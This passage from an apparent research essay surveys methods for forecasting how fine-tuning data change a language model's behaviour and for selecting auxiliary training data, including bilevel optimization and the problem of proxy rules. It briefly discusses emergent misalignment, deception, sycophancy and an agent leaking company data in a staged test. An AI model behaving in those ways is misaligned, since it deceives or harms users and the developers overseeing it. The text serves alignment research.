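The method predicted the right direction in three of the four cases, but it greatly underestimated the change for Reagan. A larger model's preference for pandas rose to 63.4%, compared with a prediction of 23.2%. The method predicted the wrong direction for New York City, where the preference fell. Fine-tuning on neutral data had lowered that preference to 0.8%, so the fall probably came from fine-tuning in general, which the method does not imitate.

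Even these results are optimistic, because Wang and colleagues tried values of α from 0 to 8 and reported the best result. A developer cannot choose α that way before training the model. The method took about a fifth as much computing time as fine-tuning, but the developer has to know which preference to ask about.

Other researchers have used a model's internal activity to predict how training data will change its whole ranking of values. Their predictions were better than chance for most of the datasets they tried. Much of this success may come from a single trait, however, because many values rise or fall together when a model becomes more willing to refuse requests. The method also failed on a preference dataset meant to make models harmless. It predicted a safer model because the preferred reply in each pair was safer than the rejected one, but training made the model less safe. Many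 of the preferred replies were less safe than what the model would have written itself, so predictions need to account for how the model already behaves.

An even simpler idea is to put training examples in the model's prompt and see how it answers other questions. This predicts the effects of fine-tuning reasonably well for questions like the examples, but poorly outside the training domain. For instance, fine-tuning on flawed examples can cause emergent misalignment even when putting the same examples in a prompt does not.

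A model can learn to make better predictions from such examples. In one experiment, researchers showed a model examples of bad advice from one field and trained it to reproduce the answers that a fine-tuned copy gave in another field. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way predicted how misaligned fine-tuned copies would be in new fields better than ordinary prompting did, but a 0.5-billion-parameter model did not beat simple averages. People could probably have guessed these results too, since training on bad career advice plausibly leads to bad financial advice. The researchers tried and failed to produce less predictable cases in models of up to 14 billion parameters.

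### What the data do not determine

The outcome also depends on the model and the details of training. Chen and colleagues estimated that the dataset accounted for 33% of the variation in their benchmark, the model for 19% and the failure mode for 8%. The other 40% came from particular combinations of model and dataset and from measurement noise. A forecaster that reads only the data cannot predict most of that 40%.

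*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models. In most cases, stopping training early prevented it while preserving over 90% of performance on the fine-tuning task. Betley and colleagues found no such benefit from early stopping with insecure code, so the benefit may depend on the model and the data. Either way, a forecast of how a dataset will affect generalization applies only to a particular amount of training.

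Forecasts of overall misalignment may also be too vague to act on. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) measured eight kinds of misbehaviour in eight open models fine-tuned on 13 datasets. Models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways. A developer who wants to add data against deception needs a forecast for deception specifically. The four-signal forecaster gives a separate forecast for each failure mode, but for any one dataset those forecasts differ mainly because some failures were more common in earlier runs. It may therefore miss a dataset that causes an unusual failure.

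### Flagging data and choosing data

A forecaster can be useful for flagging bad data even if it isn't very accurate, because a false alarm only leads to an extra test. Suppose a developer has 1,000 combinations of dataset and failure mode, and fine-tuning would cause a problem in 220 of them. Her forecaster flags 70% of the problems and clears 70% of the harmless cases, which is about as accurate as the four-signal forecaster. She would test the 388 flagged cases and find 154 of the 220 problems. She would skip more than 60% of the tests but miss 66 problems, so she would still have to audit the trained model.

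Choosing auxiliary data is harder, because she has to find the best of many harmless-looking candidates and avoid any that steer the model the wrong way. Suppose the steering effects of 20 candidates follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The table gives the expected effect of the dataset she ends up with, assuming her tests are exact.

| How she chooses | Expected effect, in points |
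|---|---|
| At random | 0 |
| Highest prediction, if predictions correlate with effects at 0.45 | +4.2 |
| Best of five random candidates, after testing all five | +5.8 |
| Highest prediction, if the correlation is 0.7 | +6.5 |
| Best of the five highest predictions at 0.45, after testing all five | +8.0 |
| Perfect prediction | +9.3 |

At a correlation of 0.45, the candidate with the highest prediction would steer the model the wrong way about 18% of the time. At 0.7, this would fall to about 5%. A modest correlation is therefore enough to draw up a shortlist if the developer can test the intended behaviour, but a developer who has to rely on the prediction alone would want roughly 0.7 or more.

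Even 0.45 may be too optimistic for a developer who has to rank sources for a single target, because Liu and colleagues calculated it across many sources and targets at once. They also trained each model on one value at a time, whereas a developer would train on the auxiliary dataset together with the main data. Predictions from single sources can fail for such mixtures, as Wu's probes did. The transfer map predicted accuracy on new mixtures fairly well, but only after many training runs on other mixtures. None of these forecasting studies tried to predict how adding a dataset would change whether a model learns the intended behaviour or a proxy that fits the main data equally well.

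## Choosing auxiliary tasks when the intended behaviour is hard to test

A developer doesn't have to forecast the effect of each auxiliary dataset separately. She can give all the candidates to an algorithm that adjusts their weights according to how well the trained model does. This method, usually called *bilevel optimization*, has two nested loops. The inner loop trains the model on the main task and the weighted auxiliary tasks. The outer loop changes the weights to lower the main task's loss on held-out data:

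choose φ to minimize L_held-out(W*(φ)), where W*(φ) minimizes L_main(W) + Σ φ_i · L_i(W)

W is the model's parameters and φ_i is the weight on auxiliary task i. The outer loop cannot use the training loss as its objective because, as *LLM Data Selection and Utilization via Dynamic Bi-level Optimization* (2025) points out, a selector that weights all the training data could make that loss small by setting every weight to zero.

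### Differentiating through training

Trying ten weights for each of five auxiliary tasks would take 100,000 training runs. Navon, Achituve and colleagues (2020), in *Auxiliary Learning by Implicit Differentiation*, avoided this search by calculating how the end point of training would move if a weight changed slightly. Their method, AuxiLearn, uses the formula

dL_held-out/dφ = -(∂L_held-out/∂W) · H⁻¹ · (∂²L_train/∂φ∂W)

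The last factor is how much the training gradient changes when the weight changes. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Its inverse turns that change in the gradient into a shift in the final parameters, and the first factor turns that shift into a change in held-out loss.

Suppose a model has one parameter w, and each loss is half the squared distance from a target value. The target is 1 for the noisy main training data, 3 for the auxiliary task and 2 for the held-out data. With φ = 0, training ends at w = 1. There the last factor is 1 - 3 = -2 and H is 1, so raising φ moves w upward at a rate of 2. The held-out loss has a slope of -1 there, so its derivative with respect to φ is -1 × 2 = -2, and the outer loop raises the weight. It stops at φ = 1, where training ends at w = 2. The lookahead score, by contrast, measures only the next gradient step.

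A network with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries, so AuxiLearn approximates the inverse Hessian with a few terms of a series, which requires only Hessian-vector products. AuxiLearn also adjusts the task weights during training, with some ordinary training steps between adjustments.

Navon and colleagues tested AuxiLearn on recognizing 200 species of bird from five labelled photographs per species. The auxiliary tasks were predicting 312 attributes, such as the shape of the bill. Accuracy was 35.5% with the main task alone, 41.5% with equal weights on the auxiliary tasks and 41.7% with weights learned directly. Combining the losses with a multi-layer linear network, which can represent only weighted sums, raised accuracy to 45.8%, and a non-linear network raised it to 47.1%. Most of the improvement over equal weights therefore did not require a non-linear combination.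 Navon and colleagues attribute at least part of this improvement to the extra layers, which can make learning faster and more stable.

The held-out photographs came from the training set, so any proxy in the training photographs would usually hold in them too. The outer loop can also overfit. In an artificial example, adjusting a single auxiliary parameter was enough to fit held-out sets of any size, whatever their labels.

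### Bargaining over each update

Shamsian, Navon and colleagues (2023), in *Auxiliary Learning as an Asymmetric Bargaining Game*, changed how the inner loop combines the tasks. Their method, AuxiNash, borrows a formula from game theory for dividing a benefit between parties with unequal bargaining power. At each step it looks for the parameter change Δ, of limited length, that maximizes

Σ p_i · log(g_i · Δ)

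where g_i is the direction that lowers task i's loss fastest and p_i is that task's bargaining power. The logarithm rules out any change that fails to help one of the tasks. The solution is a weighted sum of the directions, Δ = Σ α_i g_i, in which each weight satisfies α_i · (g_i · Δ) = p_i.

For example, suppose two tasks have gradients at right angles, with lengths 1 and 10, and bargaining powers of 0.8 and 0.2. Their contributions to the update have lengths √0.8 ≈ 0.89 and √0.2 ≈ 0.45. The second gradient doesn't dominate the update, although it would dominate a plain sum because it is ten times as long. Every 25 steps, the outer loop adjusts the bargaining powers by implicit differentiation.

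The table shows how well the predicted regions overlapped with the true ones when the main task was to label every pixel by object type. The scores are percentages, averaged over three seeds.

| Method | Street scenes | Indoor scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Main task only | 48.6 | 38.3 |
| AuxiLearn | 36.2 | 38.6 |
| Bargaining with equal, fixed powers | 51.1 | 39.8 |
| AuxiNash | 52.5 | 40.8 |

On street scenes, AuxiLearn did much worse than training on the main task alone. Bargaining with equal power for each task achieved about three fifths of AuxiNash's gain on both datasets, so the method of combining gradients seems to have mattered more than the learned preferences.

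AuxiNash normally estimates its "held-out" loss from separate batches of the training data. When Shamsian and colleagues instead reserved a tenth of the data for this estimate, the scores fell to 51.8 and 38.9, so the extra training data helped accuracy more than an independent check did. Neither choice helps with steering if the proxy holds in all the data.

### Selection in language-model training

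Recent work applies two-level selection to language model training text, where the main difficulty is the amount of computation required. *DataRater* (2025) learns to score training text by training eight models with 400 million parameters each, which takes about 58% of the computation needed to train one model with a billion parameters.

*BLADE* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the Hessian by comparing two copies of a model. One copy trains only on selected text, while the other also trains on the held-out data. The method selects the tokens on which the first copy's loss exceeds the second's by the most, and periodically resets the second copy to match the first. A 13-billion-parameter model trained on 3 billion selected tokens of mathematical web text averaged 54.4% on nine mathematics tests, compared with 42.8% for the same number of randomly chosen tokens and 52.5% for an earlier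 method with a fixed second copy.

The held-out data in that experiment were mathematics problems, much like the tests. *BLISS* (2025) explicitly states the underlying assumption that validation data can stand in for the tasks a model will later face because the two often have similar distributions. This assumption does not hold for a proxy that fails after deployment.

*Select-then-differentiate* (Masiha, Shen and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem of proxies more closely. Large networks have many solutions with nearly the same training loss but very different validation performance, whereas most two-level methods assume that the inner loop has a single best solution. The method compares several of these solutions, keeps the one with the lowest held-out loss and calculates the gradient for the weights at that solution. A practical version had the best scores on two mathematics benchmarks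 with all four language models tested. The intended rule and a proxy are also solutions with the same training loss, but the method can choose between them only if their held-out losses differ.

The outer loop can be very powerful when its target is precise. In *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*, Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to paraphrase Wikipedia articles so that training another model on the paraphrases embedded a QR code in that model's weights. If training text can have such a specific effect, a developer's harder problem is giving the selector a target that represents the intended behaviour.

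### When the selector cannot tell two rules apart

Suppose the intended rule and the proxy give the same answers on every example used to select the auxiliary task. A model that follows the intended rule and a model that follows the proxy then have the same outputs on those examples, so any score based on outputs, such as loss or accuracy, is the same for both. If one auxiliary task produces the first model and another produces the second, selecting by those scores can find the right task only by luck. In the two-input network, for instance, the auxiliary targets s·x1 and s·x2 both lead to a held-out loss of exactly zero.

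Neither more data of the same kind nor a better search method would distinguish the intended rule from others that fit the examples equally well. *Generating Auxiliary Tasks with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) replaces the nested optimization with a reinforcement-learning agent that chooses auxiliary labels and weights, but scoring the agent on the same examples provides no more information about the intended rule.

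If the proxy predicts the labels better than the intended rule, the selector will choose the auxiliary task that strengthens the proxy. With a larger held-out set, it will make this mistake more consistently.

The problem can remain even when the data contain examples on which the two rules disagree. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) describes coloured digits whose shape matches the label 75% of the time and whose colour matches it 85% of the time. These data could have arisen in at least two ways. The shape could be the stable, intended feature, while the colour matches the label 80% of the time in one half of the data and 90% in the other. Or the colour could be the stable feature, while the shape matches 80% of the time in one half and 70% in the other. Pooling the halves gives exactly the same data in both cases. Lin and colleagues proved that a similar ambiguity exists for pooled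 data in general.

They also built both versions and tested EIIL, a method that guesses how to divide the data into settings. After the unstable feature changed, EIIL's accuracy was 67.2% when shape was the intended feature and 17.8% when colour was. EIIL has a built-in preference that happened to suit the first version. A method that was told which half each example came from scored 66.4% and 84.7% respectively.

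Knowing the settings helps only if the proxy behaves differently in them. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, showed that the intended feature can be impossible to identify, even with unlimited data, when the settings do not change the proxy in distinguishable ways. In a linear model they analyse, the number of examples needed from each setting is proportional to

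1 / (number of settings · γ²)

where γ measures how much the settings differ. By this formula, two settings are as informative as eight settings that differ half as much, with the same number of examples from each. The wolf developer would do better to photograph animals in a desert than in four more snowfields.

A developer who has no examples that distinguish the intended behaviour from a proxy can rely on an assumption about which features are likely to be the intended ones. Skenderi, Capogrosso and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangled Latent Spaces Facilitate Data-Driven Auxiliary Learning*, use such an assumption to create auxiliary tasks. Their method separates the image features that matter for the main task from the rest, groups images by one of the remaining features, and trains the network to predict the groups as well. They assume that learning an unrelated task helps the main one.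 But if the groups correspond to backgrounds, the new task could strengthen the network's reliance on background as a proxy. The data may not reveal this mistake. *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (2023) notes that the conditions under which extra information identifies the right features cannot be verified without more assumptions.

The remaining option is for a developer to find out which auxiliary tasks work against known proxies in a setting where researchers know the answer, then use the same kind for her own problem. *SEAL* (2024) reused a data selector learned on small models to make the fine-tuning of larger ones safer. This saves computation, but the safety goal was the same for both. Reuse on a different problem is riskier. For example, the transfer map for types of exercise carried over much better to new models than to a new subject.

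### Training on the disambiguating examples instead

A developer who has disambiguating examples should train on them directly if they are easy to get and resemble the situations the model will face. In CoinRun, moving the coin in 2% of the levels solved most of the problem without any auxiliary task.

Xiao, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Bilevel Data Curation for LLM Fine-tuning*, compared this approach with two-level selection. They had a small set of trusted examples and a large dataset of mixed quality. "Direct mixing" trains on both and gives a share ρ of the total weight to the large dataset. They proved that selection reaches a lower loss on the trusted examples whenever ρ exceeds

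ρ_c = Δ_large / (Δ_trusted + Δ_large)

Here Δ_large is the extra loss on the trusted examples if the model fits the large dataset perfectly, and Δ_trusted is the extra loss on the large dataset if the model fits the trusted examples perfectly. If Δ_large is 0.1 and Δ_trusted is 0.3, the threshold is 25%. The proof assumes that the model can fit every example in the large dataset.

In a test that mixed unsafe conversations into the large dataset, the loss on held-out safe data was 0.88 with direct mixing at ρ = 0.5 and 0.85 with selection. The gain is small, and a different mixing share might have done better than 0.88. Because the selection method also trains the model on the trusted examples while it reweights the rest, the result supports training on trusted examples and filtering the other data, rather than using trusted examples only for selection.

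A developer should still sometimes keep the examples out of training. If she has only 40, a large model can memorize them without learning the rule, just as models have learned stand-in alignment data without behaving better elsewhere. Choosing one of 20 auxiliary datasets extracts at most log₂ 20, or about 4.3, bits of information from the 40 examples, so the choice can't overfit them much. This advantage disappears if the selector instead tunes hundreds of weights. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) fine-tunes models on a single safety example, but it uses two-level selection to find that example in a larger safety dataset, so it doesn't help a developer who starts with only a few.

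Good behaviour is also easier to grade than to demonstrate in some situations. A developer may be able to stage an elaborate test in which an agent could leak company data, and recognize a leak, but be unable to write a realistic record of good behaviour for training. In other cases, the available examples come from a different domain than the intended behaviour. Training on corrections about capital cities did not make a model correct wrong sums, but a developer could still use those corrections to judge which of several auxiliary datasets makes a model less sycophantic in general. Nobody has shown how well a dataset chosen this way would work in the intended domain.

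The developer also needs examples for testing. Once a model has trained on all 40, good answers to them no longer show that it learned the intended rule. If she trains on 20 and tests on the other 20, the standard error of the measured share of intended answers can be as large as 11 percentage points.

### The best of 20 useless candidates

Using the examples for selection also makes them less useful as a test. Suppose a developer tries 20 auxiliary datasets that have no steering effect, and each measurement has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The highest of the 20 measurements will be, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest-scoring dataset will appear to beat the baseline by an average of 1.87 × 3 = 5.6 points.

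Averaging four runs of each candidate halves the noise to 1.5 points and the expected false gain to 2.8 points. It also reduces the chance that at least one useless candidate will appear to help by 5 points or more, from 62% with one run each to about 1%.

If the candidates' true effects do differ, part of the measured gain is real. The table also includes a case where these effects have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 3 points. All figures are expected values, in percentage points, for the highest-scoring candidate.

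| Runs per candidate | Measured gain, all useless | Measured gain, effects vary | True gain, effects vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6 | 7.9 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 2.8 | 6.3 | 5.0 |

Extra runs improve both the choice of candidate and the estimate of its effect, but even with four runs, the winner's score overstates its true effect by more than a point. The developer should train the chosen candidate and the baseline again with new random seeds, test both on examples that weren't used in the selection, and report only that comparison. The test needs new examples as well as new seeds because the candidate may have won by suiting the particular questions in the first test. If she then uses the second test to choose among improved versions, she needs a third test with new examples.

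Small tests make the problem worse. One of the nine tests that Wang and colleagues used for BLADE has only 32 questions, so a single answer changes the score by 3.1 points. They warn that its results vary a lot. If a model is right half the time, a test needs about 280 questions to reduce the standard error to 3 points, even with no variation between training runs.

### A test with a known proxy

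An experiment could test whether any selection method finds auxiliary data that steer a model correctly. The invented clerk's job of assigning ships' crews would be a suitable main task, because the charter and the cheapest-crew rule agree on every demonstration and researchers can easily generate cases where they disagree. They should run the experiment twice, with the charter as the intended rule the first time and the cheapest-crew rule the second. A selector that uses only the demonstrations has the same information both times, so it must make the same choice and cannot be reliably right in both. If a selector is reliably right in both, information about the intended rule has leaked into the selection. Running both versions would also show when a method like EIIL succeeds only because its built-in preference happens to suit one of them.

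Before training, the researchers would choose 20 candidate datasets of equal size and record the effects they predict for each, so that the results also test their predictions. They would then train a model on each candidate together with the main data, because the effects can depend on training on both together. *Representation-Aligned Auxiliary Supervision for Language Model Adaptation* (2026) found that learning skills separately and combining them afterwards did not give the same gains as training on them jointly.

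The experiment would also need several controls.

| Added to the main data | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Shows which rule the model learns by default |
| Unrelated text, same amount | Separates the effect of the content from that of extra training |
| A candidate's questions with shuffled answers | Shows whether correct answers matter |
| Text that openly favours the proxy | Confirms that the test can detect a harmful effect |
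| The disambiguating examples used for selection | Shows whether training on them works better |

For each model, the researchers would report accuracy on familiar cases separately from the share of intended answers on disambiguating cases. They would also split the disambiguating cases by whether they resemble the auxiliary data. They would score the crews the clerk chooses, because a model can recite the charter without following it.

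Training on each candidate four times would take 80 runs, which is practical with a small model. The researchers would then train on the best candidate and on the unrelated-text control ten more times each, and test the resulting models on new cases. If scores have a standard deviation of 3 points across runs, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 1.3 points, so a true effect of 5 points would be easy to detect.

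Existing work includes simpler checks with a known answer. In *Lower-Level Agnostic Bilevel Optimization* (2026), a selector learns weights for groups of prompts and replies, and a good selector should give more weight to the group of preferred replies. This tests whether a selector can find training data that lower its validation loss. Testing steering would require validation data that leave the choice between the two rules open, or that contain only a few examples that settle it.

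Success against one known proxy might not carry over to an unknown one. The researchers could build ten main tasks with different proxies, use nine to choose a kind of auxiliary data, and test that choice on the tenth. They could repeat this with each task left out in turn to measure how often a choice based on known proxies is also right for a new one.
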